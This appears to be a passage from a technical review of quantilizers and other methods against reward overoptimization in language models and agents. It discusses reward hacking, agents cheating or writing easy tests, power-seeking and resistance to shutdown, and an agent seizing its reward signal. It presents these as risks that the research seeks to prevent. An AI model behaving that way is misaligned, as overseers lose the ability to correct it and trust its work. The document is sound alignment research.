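The theorem covers quantilizers, although the paper doesn't apply it to them. If proxy scores are normally distributed and the correlation is 0.9, a 0.1-quantilizer gains 1.75 standard deviations on the proxy and is certain to gain at least 0.5 in true reward. A weaker proxy requires milder selection to guarantee a gain. At a correlation of 0.8, the 0.1-quantilizer has no guaranteed gain, but a 0.5-quantilizer is certain to gain about 0.25.

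A correlation is probably easier to estimate than Taylor's average hidden cost, because designers can check a sample of ordinary behaviour. But both estimates can miss rare disasters, and a disaster missing from the sample can still greatly lower the true correlation.

### Comparing where policies end up

Laidlaw and colleagues also changed what the penalty compares. The usual KL penalty compares the actions two policies take in each state, whereas theirs compares the policies' *occupancy measures*, which record how often each policy visits each state and what it does there. This second change mattered more in their experiments than the first.

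A simulation of diabetes treatment shows why. Its proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy differs little from it at each step, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visits responds to that drift. Taylor had raised a related problem when she warned that density ratios multiply over repeated decisions. However, the penalty would not catch her example of a dangerous program hidden in a million share orders unless each state's description included the orders so far.

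Visits are hard to compare directly, so the researchers trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and based the penalty on its output. They tested the method on five tasks: the traffic and diabetes simulations, a simulated pandemic, a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, and a chatbot. The table shows the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), with traffic and diabetes in thousands.

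| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL on visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | Same as actions |
| Chi-squared on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | Same as actions |
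| *Base policy, for comparison* | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |

Every penalty avoided the collapse shown in the first row. Comparing visits instead of actions made a large difference in the diabetes task, where penalties on actions did no better than the base policy. Replacing KL with chi-squared made less difference. It clearly helped in the tomato task, but the improvement in the chatbot task was 0.13 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 between runs under the KL penalty. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty that counted only states, not actions, did best.

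The table also shows each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. Designers who can't observe true reward would have to choose the strength some other way, and the theorem gives them a formula only for chi-squared.

Laidlaw and colleagues cite Taylor and list quantilizers, alongside mild optimization and side-effect penalties, as alternative ways to avoid reward hacking. They don't include a quantilizer in their experiments or mention that its cap also limits the chi-squared divergence.

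### Sampling more without selecting harder

Developers can also apply a chi-squared penalty when choosing among a model's answers, which requires no training. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) first described how best-of-n can fail. Drawing more answers makes it more likely that a good one is among them, but the reward model's average error on the chosen answer can be as high as √n · ε, where ε is the square root of its average squared error under the base distribution. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, that limit is 0.1 for best-of-100 and 1, the entire range, for best-of-10,000.

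The square root comes from best-of-n's cap on density ratios. The same calculation gives a bound of ε/√q for a quantilizer, so a 0.01-quantilizer's average error is at most 10 times ε. Taylor's bound allows a factor of 100 because she assumed a limit only on the average cost, not on the average squared cost.

Huang and colleagues proved that in some problems no choice of n gives best-of-n the best achievable guarantee. Ignoring constants, its shortfall in true reward can be as large as ε^(2/3) when another method could keep it to ε. For an ε of 0.001, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001. They attribute this to the fact that n sets both how much computation the method uses and how strongly it selects.

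Their own method, *InferenceTimePessimism*, separates the two. It works as follows:

1. The model writes N answers, and the reward model scores them.
2. From these scores, the method calculates a cut-off. Answers below it get a weight of zero, and answers above it get a weight proportional to how far they exceed it.
3. The model writes new answers, and the method accepts each one with a probability proportional to its weight. The first accepted answer is the output.

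The weights are the density ratios that maximize proxy reward minus a chi-squared penalty. Like a quantilizer, the method discards everything below a cut-off, but it gives more weight to higher scores among the rest. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a 0.1-quantilizer gives every answer in the top tenth a ratio of 10. At the same chi-squared divergence, the chi-squared method uses the top 13 percent, with ratios that rise from 0 to 15. Its average score is 0.956, compared with 0.950 for the quantilizer.

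Once the penalty strength is set, a larger N makes the sampling more accurate without making the selection stricter, so the guarantee doesn't get worse. In the paper's figures for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the new method's levelled off.

Quantilizers, which date from 2016, have the same property. An agent that picks at random from the top tenth of its draws is a 0.1-quantilizer whether it draws 100 answers or 100,000. Huang and colleagues' survey of related work in their main text covers many sampling methods but not quantilization.

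Soft best-of-n, which picks among the n draws at random but favours high scores, also has a separate setting for how hard it selects. Aminian and colleagues measure the reward model's error differently depending on this setting. At the softest setting, the measure is the average squared error, and it approaches the square of the largest error as selection approaches ordinary best-of-n. Softer selection is safer in their analysis because its guarantee depends less on the reward model's worst mistake. Their main survey of related work doesn't mention quantilization either.

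That survey mentions a concurrent paper by Khalaf and colleagues that introduces *Best-of-Poisson* and a framework for hedging against overoptimization in best-of-n and soft best-of-n. As its name suggests, Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of answers. If that number doesn't depend on the answers themselves, the counting argument for best-of-n still applies, and the method multiplies any answer's probability by at most the average number of draws.

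### Staying where the reward model has data

The methods above measure distance from the language model. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that distance from the reward model's training data matters instead. An answer can be unusual for the language model and still resemble answers in that data.

They call an answer *supported* if each of its tokens could have come next in the reward model's training data. Unsupported answers became more common as their reinforcement-learning runs went on. When both answers in a pair were supported, the proxy picked the one the gold model preferred 75.9 percent of the time. For unsupported answers, the figure was 58.1 percent, not far above chance.

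Training estimates the future reward of each possible next token. Dai and colleagues give unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leave the other estimates unchanged. They proved that training then converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens. A KL penalty, by contrast, also discourages unusual answers that the reward model could have scored accurately. In their experiments, the method prevented overoptimization better than the alternatives they tried.

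This rule restricts which answers the model can give but doesn't limit how much more likely any of them becomes. A quantilizer behaves the same way as q approaches zero. The approach therefore relies on the reward model being accurate everywhere in the supported region, and an accuracy of 75.9 percent leaves many errors to exploit. Dai and colleagues also train the reward model to predict the next token, and they use these predictions, which can also be wrong, to judge what the training data supports. Cohen and colleagues (2024) studied the related problem of a trusted base that is itself a learned model. Dai and colleagues discuss KL penalties and combinations of several reward models as related work, but not quantilization.

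### How much selection the data can support

With all these methods, someone still has to decide how strongly to select for high reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates that decision to the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model.

In their model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of σ. A set of M comparisons mentions at most 2M answers, and nothing distinguishes the answers it leaves out. If a fraction *p* of all answers are relevant to any given question, the developer can at best pick the top one out of about 2*p*M. The best of many normal draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number, so for a KL budget of K nats:

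gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2*p*M)})

A larger budget raises the ceiling only until K reaches the logarithm of the amount of relevant data. More data also raises it slowly. If *p* is 1, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by about 9 percent. Aouad and colleagues tested this pattern with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results.

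A q-quantilizer uses ln(1/q) nats, so the formula suggests that a q much below 1/(2*p*M) is pointless, because the data isn't enough to distinguish such a small top fraction from the answers just below it. The paper doesn't draw this conclusion, and its survey of related work doesn't mention quantilizers. Designers could calculate this lower limit for q without knowing the hidden cost, which Taylor's formula for q requires. But a quantilizer may need a much larger q to be safe, since the model doesn't include disasters and its ceiling levels off where Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall.

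### The missing experiment

A limited search for papers from October 2025 onwards found none that runs a quantilizer on a language model. One result, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), addresses reward overoptimization by lowering the scores of answers that are atypical of the model, then choosing the highest-scoring of n answers as usual.

A basic test would take little work because it requires no new answers. Anyone with a large set of answers scored by both a proxy and a gold model, as in the 2022 experiments, could rank them by proxy score and average the gold scores of the top tenth, the top hundredth and so on. The results would probably resemble the best-of-n curve, with n at about 1.5/q, where q is the fraction of answers kept. Quantilizers and KL-penalized training should differ most on answers that are very rare, very harmful and scored highly by the proxy, and an ordinary test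 set with a few thousand questions might not produce any.

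## 2024: what happens when the trusted base is itself a learned model

Taylor's guarantee and the formulas for KL penalties assume the agent has access to the exact base distribution. In practice, developers have to substitute a model trained to imitate people. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines how this substitution affects a KL limit when the agent is very capable.

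Michael Cohen and Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley wrote the paper with Yoshua Bengio and Marcus Hutter, a co-author of the 2017 paper on corrupted rewards. They call quantilization "closely related" to KL regularization, citing Taylor, Everitt and colleagues, and Carey. They don't analyse quantilization further, and their theorems are about other limits.

### Close to the model but far from the person

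Training an imitator to predict a person's actions keeps the forward KL divergence from the person to the imitator small. This divergence heavily penalizes the imitator for omitting something the person does, but barely penalizes it for adding something the person never does.

Cohen and colleagues show the consequence with a choice between two outcomes. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a pharmacist never hands out a certain lethal dose, but an imitator trained on her records does so 1 percent of the time. The divergence from the pharmacist to the imitator is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so by this measure the imitator is very accurate. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the pharmacist, because the agent sometimes hands out the lethal dose and she never does.

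### Why new situations are the weak point

The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that uses *Solomonoff induction*, a prediction method that treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the data. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight. Simple explanations therefore get more weight, but any program that fits all the data so far keeps some.

The proof works as follows:

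1. Take any program that has predicted the person well.
2. Write a second program that copies the first until some event that has never happened before, then switches to a plan that earns nearly the maximum reward.
3. The two programs have made identical predictions so far, so the data cannot favour either. The second has a lower weight only because it is longer.
4. When the new event happens, the second program predicts the high-reward plan, so the imitator has to give that plan some probability.

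If the second program is Δ bits longer, the imitator gives the plan at least about 2^−Δ times the probability that an agent following the plan would give it. The agent can then follow the plan for the rest of its existence at a total KL divergence of about 0.69Δ nats. The extra bits describe the event, the reward and a search for a good plan. If Δ is 1,000, the total is about 693 nats, or about 0.00007 nats per token over the agent's next 10 million tokens.

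The amount of training data doesn't appear in this formula. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this happens extremely slowly. Some simple event always remains. Reaching step one trillion, for example, is new when it happens and takes very few words to describe. An agent could imitate people faithfully until then and use its KL budget only afterwards. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

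The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. The result is alarming only if getting nearly maximal reward is dangerous, as it would be if the agent had to seize control of its own reward signal to do so.

Limiting *total variation* instead of KL divergence would make things worse. Total variation, another common measure of distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of outcomes. Even if the base distribution were perfect, a limit of 0.01 would let an agent spend 1 percent of its time doing something a person never does. A finite KL divergence at least rules out anything with a base probability of zero.

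### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. One copy wrote a student's replies in a conversation with a teacher. Another copy was the base distribution for the teacher, which the researchers trained by reinforcement learning. A small sentiment model scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward.

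The researchers first tried the usual KL penalty on each token, but had trouble setting its strength. Either the penalty did not restrain the teacher once it had found a high-scoring strategy, or the teacher never learned anything. They therefore designed a network that enforced a limit on the KL divergence over the whole 256-token conversation. They trained three teachers with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

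The teachers drifted towards sending empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which count as neutral and earn 0.5 each. Empty turns are also short, so many more of them fit in a conversation. The 20-nat teachers even switched from double to single spacing to fit more in. The 10-nat budget was too small for that change, and those teachers sent empty messages less reliably, but they used nearly all their budget moving in the same direction.

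Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, the base model predicted more of them, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation but kept the same limit on total divergence, the average per token halved, yet the 10-nat teachers were silent about as often as before and the 20-nat teachers more often. The average is therefore a poor guide to how strangely a model behaves, and the paper advises developers to watch the total instead.

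An automated judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat teacher | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat teacher | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat teachers | 10-nat teacher, 82.3% | 10-nat teacher, 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues say that their experiment doesn't test one step of their argument. In the theory, plans with nearly maximal reward are simple because a short program can search for them, but the silence in the experiment is simple for a different reason. They also consider present systems too weak to show the full failure, and describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

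The role of the imitator's error is less certain than the paper suggests. A teacher that is always silent can stay within 10 nats of the base model only if the model gives silence a probability of at least about one in 22,000. The researchers doubt that teachers stay silent throughout that many real conversations, and infer that the teachers in the experiment moved further from real people than from the model. But they didn't measure this, and text from the web may include blank worksheets and dialogue templates. Even if the base model matched real people exactly, a limit of 10 nats could still allow a rare action to become common. The experiment is better evidence that an optimizer can reach simple, unwanted behaviour while staying close to the base model. The paper offers this as part of the explanation for the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured.

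### What the error does to a quantilizer

The paper doesn't apply its result to quantilizers, so what follows is inferred from Taylor's definition. If a person would never take a harmful action but the imitator gives it probability ε, a q-quantilizer takes it with probability at most ε/q. Taylor's guarantee still holds relative to the imitator but fails relative to the person, because no multiple of zero is as large as a positive probability.

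The absolute risk can still be small. With ε at one in a billion and q = 0.01, it is at most one in 10 million.

The quality of the imitation also limits ε. If the KL divergence from the person to the imitator is κ nats, the probability that the imitator does something the person would never do is at most κ. The probability that a quantilizer does such a thing is therefore at most κ/q, which is 1 percent for κ = 0.001 and q = 0.1. That quantilizer's KL divergence from the imitator is 2.30 nats, and an optimizer with the same divergence could do such things about 43 percent of the time.

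This bound is useful only if κ is small for everything the agent chooses at once. An imitator that is off by 0.01 nats per token is off by 5 nats over a 500-token answer, which makes the bound useless for the whole answer.

Repetition can also turn a tiny error into a large one. This table assumes that the same harmful action, with ε at one in a billion, is available at every decision:

| Separate decisions | Person | Imitator | 0.01-quantilizer, at most |
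|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 million | 0 | 1% | 63% |

If the harm requires several unusual steps in a row, the factors of 1/q multiply instead. The silent teachers also suggest that ε may not stay fixed. An imitator predicts the next action from everything that has happened so far, including the agent's odd behaviour, so one strange step can make the next more likely under the base distribution.

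In the setting of the theorem, a quantilizer that chooses whole plans is much safer than an optimizer under a KL limit. Suppose the imitator gives a dangerous plan probability 2^−1000. A 0.001-quantilizer would follow that plan with probability at most 1,000 × 2^−1000, which is effectively never. An optimizer with the same KL divergence from the imitator, 6.9 nats, could follow it about 1 percent of the time.

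Most of that advantage disappears if the agent quantilizes each step separately. With q = 0.5, it could make the plan 2^1000 times as likely over 1,000 steps, which cancels the entire safety margin. The theorem also gives only a minimum for the probability the imitator assigns to such plans, and a real imitator might assign them a much higher one.

### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is to change the imitator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had designed one that deliberately underestimates how likely the person is to take each action:

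1. It considers many models of the person and updates their weights as it watches the person act.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those above it.
3. It gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of these models gives it.
4. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. The imitator uses the remainder as its probability of asking the person to act instead.

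In their toy example, the imitator helps a travel agent recommend restaurants to three clients, who leave if the recommendations stop suiting them. It starts with about half a million models of the agent. At one point, the models it considered plausible gave a certain kind of restaurant probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44, so it used the lowest, 0.11. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. Only about three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so it asked for help in roughly 4 percent of those.

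As long as the imitator keeps the true model of the person among its candidates, it never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, and it gives zero probability to anything the person would never do. A KL limit measured from this imitator is therefore at least as strict as one measured from the person. The chance that the imitator always keeps the true model is at least 1 − α/w, where w is that model's initial weight, so designers should set α well below w.

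The same property would repair Taylor's guarantee, though neither paper points this out. If the cautious imitator gives an action *a* probability at most γ(*a*), where γ is now the real person's distribution, a quantilizer built on the imitator takes that action with probability at most γ(*a*)/q. The quantilizer would have to ask for help whenever the probabilities the imitator gave to its own actions added up to less than q.

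Cohen and colleagues sum up the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". An ordinary Bayesian imitator excludes only actions it is certain the person it imitates would never take, and an optimizer can exploit everything else. The cautious imitator also excludes actions that the person might never take.

The paper does not test the remedy because nobody knows how to compute it for a realistic system. The definition allows up to 1/α models on the list, so if α is one in a million, the imitator might have to evaluate a million models before every action. A small collection of trained models might approximate the list, but the paper expresses reservations about this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the collection might leave out the one model that would have assigned a dangerous action a low probability.

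The guarantee also assumes that one of the models matches the person exactly. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this is often unrealistic and that they can't offer general advice on estimating w. They prove that requests for help become rarer over time, but their bound is extremely loose. In the restaurant example, if all the models start with equal weight, the sum over time of the cubed probability of asking is at most about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

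### Replies and later work

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) was published at UAI, a conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence. Its abstract still states that all cutting-edge language models use KL regularization. This was doubtful by then, since several published recipes for reasoning models had dropped the KL penalty.

A commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a LessWrong post about the paper, objected that the plan stops working once people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another added that people can recognize a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even when they would never have thought of the steps that led to it. The paper partly concedes this, claiming a route to performance somewhat above human level but not to the best performance possible. Quantilizers have the same limitation,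 because they can only select from what the base distribution contains.

A third commenter compared the silent teacher to images that fool a classifier after tiny changes to each pixel. The commenter suggested penalizing unusual behaviour at several scales, since a conversation can look normal token by token and still have a very odd summary. This would address the low ongoing penalty for the teacher's silence, but nobody in the discussion had tried it.

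In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitation on its own, rebutting six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten human extinction. This is consistent with the 2024 theorem, in which the danger comes from an optimizer seeking out behaviour that the imitator would rarely produce. A quantilizer is close to the imitator they defend when q is near 1 and close to the optimizer they warn about when q is tiny.

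*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Bengio, Cohen and others, applies the same caution to predictions of harm. It proposes keeping every sufficiently plausible theory of the world and using the most pessimistic one to set an upper bound on the chance that an action causes harm. This method also requires the true theory to be among the candidates.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that an agent that can ask a mentor for help must, in general, either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is regular enough to learn, the agent can become nearly as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a simpler test, in which the agent asks unless its situation is close to one it has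 already asked about. Designers then need a measure of closeness under which similar situations call for similar actions.

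## How later papers cite quantilization

Cohen and colleagues describe quantilization as a close relative of the KL penalty, but their theorems are about other limits. Most papers that cite Taylor mention her idea about as briefly, though a few analyse it or use it in a proof. There is no reliable dated count of citations to her paper, so the grouping below is based on about a dozen works and can't show how common each use is.

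### From main subject to passing mention

Two of these works analyse quantilization at length and test it. Everitt and colleagues proved a regret bound in 2017 and ran quantilizing agents on a grid, and Carey trained quantilizers on human recordings in 2019. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) includes quantilizers among the examples in a theorem about which agents tend to avoid being switched off.

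Other papers cite quantilization as related work. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI mention it in half a sentence, and Laidlaw and colleagues list it among alternatives to their own method. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which questions whether human preferences are the right target for AI systems, lists Taylor's paper in its references.

Most recommendations of quantilization come from forums. Carey's 2019 post ranked it among the best innovations in AI safety and complained that it had received little attention. *Explained simply quantilizers* presents it as a way to stop an AI from taking over another supercomputer when asked for as many digits of pi as possible within a year. Among the academic papers, the most favorable is the 2017 paper, which called its own quantilizing agent promising.

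### Do quantilizers avoid shutdown?

In 2021, Turner and co-authors proved that in certain environments, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. Turner and Tadepalli later showed, in a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, that many kinds of agent other than maximizers have the same tendency, so an agent that optimizes less is not necessarily easier to switch off.

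Their example is the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. If a shutdown button replaces the ghost, the agent has three possible outcomes: shutdown, cherry and apple. Its goal gives them scores of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, so there are six possible goals.

A maximizer accepts shutdown only when shutdown scores 10, which is true of two of the six goals. For each of those two, swapping shutdown's score with the cherry's or the apple's produces a goal for which the agent stays on. An agent is *retargetable* if designers can redirect its choice in this way. Each goal that leads to shutdown can be turned into two different goals that keep the agent on, so the goals for staying on outnumber the goals for shutdown two to one.

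A quantilizer also needs a base distribution. Suppose each outcome has a base probability of one third, and q = 1/3. The top third then consists of the single best outcome, so the quantilizer does exactly what a maximizer would do. Larger values of q give the following results:

| q | Chance of shutdown if it scores 10 | If it scores 5 | If it scores 0 | Goals that favour staying on | Goals that favour shutdown |
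|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 4 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 4 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2 | 0 (4 ties) |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6 | 0 |

Goals that favour staying on always outnumber those that favour shutdown. Averaged over the six goals, the chance of shutdown is one third in every row, so a milder quantilizer with this base distribution is no easier to switch off on average.

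The general theorem applies when the larger set of outcomes contains *n* copies of the smaller one, meaning the designers could swap the scores of the smaller set with those of any copy. Goals that favour the larger set then outnumber those that favour the smaller by at least *n* to one. If staying on leads to 500 times as many outcomes as shutdown, the ratio is at least 500 to one.

Turner and Tadepalli proved this for quantilizers with a uniform base distribution and any q. They also proved it for satisficers, for agents that choose the best of k random options, and even for agents that minimize their score. The result covers *Boltzmann-rational* agents too, which choose options with probability proportional to exp(U/T), where T is a temperature. The same formula gives the KL-penalized optimum with a uniform base distribution and β = T. So the tendency affects all three methods compared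 earlier when every option starts out equally likely.

The paper slightly overstates its example for satisficers, in which an agent chooses at random among outcomes that score at least 3. According to the table's caption, two thirds of the goals strictly favour survival, but in the entries only one third do and the rest are ties, as in the row for q = 2/3 above. The theorem still holds, because none of the goals favours death.

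They also had to change the definition of a quantilizer to handle ties. Taylor's version breaks them arbitrarily, so the decision could depend on the order in which the options are listed. In the new version, actions tied at the cut-off share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities. If all three outcomes tie and q = 1/3, each gets one third, whereas Taylor's version gives everything to whichever is listed first. No action's probability exceeds γ(*a*)/q under either version, so her guarantee still holds.

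### Why a human base distribution changes the answer

The proof works for rules that depend only on the options' scores, so that swapping two scores swaps the corresponding choices. A quantilizer with an uneven base distribution also depends on each option's base probability, so swapping the scores may barely affect what it does. The paper's definition allows any base distribution, but its result for quantilizers assumes a uniform one.

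To see how much this matters, suppose the base distribution comes from people who nearly always stop work when told to. It gives shutdown a probability of 98 percent and each of the other two outcomes 1 percent. The table shows the chance that a quantilizer accepts shutdown:

| Score of shutdown | Uniform base, q = 1/3 | Human base, q = 1/3 | Human base, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
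| 5 | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 94% | 0% |

With the human base and q = 1/3, the agent favours shutdown under all six goals. It stays on at most 6 percent of the time, three times the base probability of 2 percent, as Taylor's cap requires. At q = 0.01, the top fraction is small enough to contain only one way of staying on, and the agent behaves like a maximizer again.

The 98 percent is an invented figure, and it would be wrong for many kinds of human behaviour, since people protect their lives, save money and seek promotion. If designers took the base distribution from how people respond to threats against themselves, a quantilizer would resist shutdown too. The designers would need examples of people in a position like the agent's, such as employees whose manager cancels a project.

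Being hard to redirect can also limit what an algorithm achieves. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that impressive learning algorithms are impressive partly because designers can redirect them. In one of their examples, the difficult Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the algorithm DQN never learned to leave the first room, and no choice of reward could make it leave. Go-Explore, which searches far more of the game, can probably learn to finish with many different collections of items.

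A quantilizer based on human behaviour gives up only some of this flexibility. Suppose people fetch the apple 49 percent of the time, fetch the cherry 49 percent, and resist shutdown 2 percent. A 1/3-quantilizer then fetches whichever fruit scores higher at least 94 percent of the time. Its designers can easily redirect it from apples to cherries, but they can't easily make it resist shutdown.

The theorem also counts goals without estimating how likely designers are to choose each one, and designers don't choose goals by shuffling scores at random. The paper states that its results don't prove that people will build power-seeking AI. The results do show that replacing a maximizer with a quantilizer isn't enough to remove the tendency to seek power.

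Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes this work as a chapter and repeats the definition of a quantilizer. Turner developed a different method for restraining agents, *attainable utility preservation*, which penalizes an agent for changing its ability to complete a range of other tasks. A factory robot that breaks a machine would incur a penalty because it could no longer do anything that requires the machine. The method needs no model of what people usually do, and Turner tested it in grid worlds and in more complex simulated environments.

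### Reviews and laboratory documents

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) cites Taylor's paper. The review appeared at IJCAI, the conference that had published the short version of the 2017 paper. It treats corrupted and gamed rewards as part of the problem of getting an advanced system to work towards the right goals, which several research agendas share. But Everitt and Hutter had helped write the 2017 paper on quantilization, so their citation is weak evidence that the idea had spread beyond the people already working on it.

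Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a more independent assessment. It discusses quantilizers under limited optimization, a group of designs meant to prevent reward hacking even if nobody detects it during training. It attributes their appeal to the intuition that an agent has to optimize harder to find a hack than to find the behaviour its designers want. It nevertheless rejects quantilizers and satisficers because they restrict the agent's planning everywhere and so would perform significantly worse: "we do not expect it will be a cost-effective safety mitigation".

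This objection has some merit. A quantilizer picks at random among good options even when the best one is harmless, such as the fastest way to sort a list. But the loss depends on q and the base distribution, and the document includes no measurement of it. In the earlier comparison by win rate, a 0.1-quantilizer came within about one percentage point of the best possible policy. The loss is much larger when only one in a million actions is useful.

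The document also describes quantilizers as choosing from the top percentiles of actions by expected value, omitting the base distribution that makes Taylor's proposal safe. Suppose a programming agent has 1,000 possible plans and the 100 with the highest scores all cheat the tests. An agent that chooses from the top tenth of that list will always cheat. If human programmers choose those 100 plans only once in 10,000 decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer that uses their choices as its base distribution will choose them at most once in 1,000.

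Another Google DeepMind paper, *MONA* (2025), includes quantilization in a table of alternatives to its own method. It describes quantilization as an agent that "does well enough" and objects that "good enough" is hard to assess, but this description sounds more like satisficing. In a separate entry, *MONA* criticizes methods that keep a policy close to a safe starting point because their measure of distance is unrelated to risk. Quantilization is one of those methods, but Taylor's theorem ties its measure of distance directly to the worst-case expected cost. *MONA* also says such methods are hard to tune, and this criticism does apply to q.

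*MONA* limits how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary training can teach it to write easy tests so that its program will pass them. Under *MONA*, the reward for the tests depends on whether an overseer approves of them, not on whether the program later passes them. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, most limited-optimization methods have not been tested in frontier systems, and *MONA* is the notable exception.

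Neither document reports using a quantilizer. Together with the citation by Gao and colleagues, they show that researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind knew of the idea, and that at least one laboratory considered it but decided against it.

### Attempts to extend it

The most direct extension applies quantilization to repeated decisions. In a 2018 forum post, V. Kosoy, whom Carey credited with the argument that quantilizers achieve the best tradeoffs, adapted the idea to finite Markov decision processes. The hidden cost becomes an unknown penalty that the agent may incur as it moves between states.

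If such penalties add up over time, the expected total is the sum, over all states and actions, of the expected number of visits times the penalty there. Designers can therefore cap the number of visits instead of the density ratio at each step. If the agent takes each action in each state at most 1/q times as often as the base policy would, its expected total penalty is at most 1/q times the base policy's, however long it works. For example, if people drive a delivery cart beside a staircase for one minute in 1,000, an agent with q = 0.1 may do so for at most one minute in 100, whether it works for a day or a year.

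Finding the highest-scoring policy under this cap is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently if there aren't too many states. The approach partly answers Taylor's question about when repeated quantilizing is safe. Unless each state records the earlier orders, it would still miss her example of a dangerous program hidden in a million share orders, because the harm there depends on the whole sequence.

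Researchers working on *soft optimization* have looked for better ways to decide how hard an agent should optimize. *AISC team report soft optimization bayes and goodhart* explains that a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to try safety research, set out in 2023 to investigate variations on the quantilizer. A commenter pointed out that reinforcement-learning researchers had already done a fair amount of work on cautious agents, which allow for uncertainty about the world to avoid traps.

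Another forum proposal would set q from a mathematical bound on how far the learned goal can be trusted. A reader who found it interesting asked, as a question for later research, how developers could agree to limit optimization when they would always be tempted to allow a little more. Each small step would do little damage until they had gone too far. The proposer agreed, but hoped that developers would be less tempted to change a value of q derived from theory than one chosen by hand.

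*Embedded Agency* raises the same worry about quantilizers generally. It describes them as appealing because designers can call a class of actions safe without having to trust any particular action in it, but risky because adjusting a setting seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. For example, with the reward model that badly overrated one answer in 1,000, lowering q from 0.01 to 0.001 eliminated the whole gain in true reward.

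*Embedded Agency* also objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds another agent. MIRI's answer to a similar worry was that a quantilizer rarely builds a maximizer if people rarely do. This helps with a single decision, but a single maximizer could permanently replace the quantilizer. If the base probability of building one is one in a million per decision, a 0.1-quantilizer could have up to a 63 percent chance of building at least one in 100,000 decisions.

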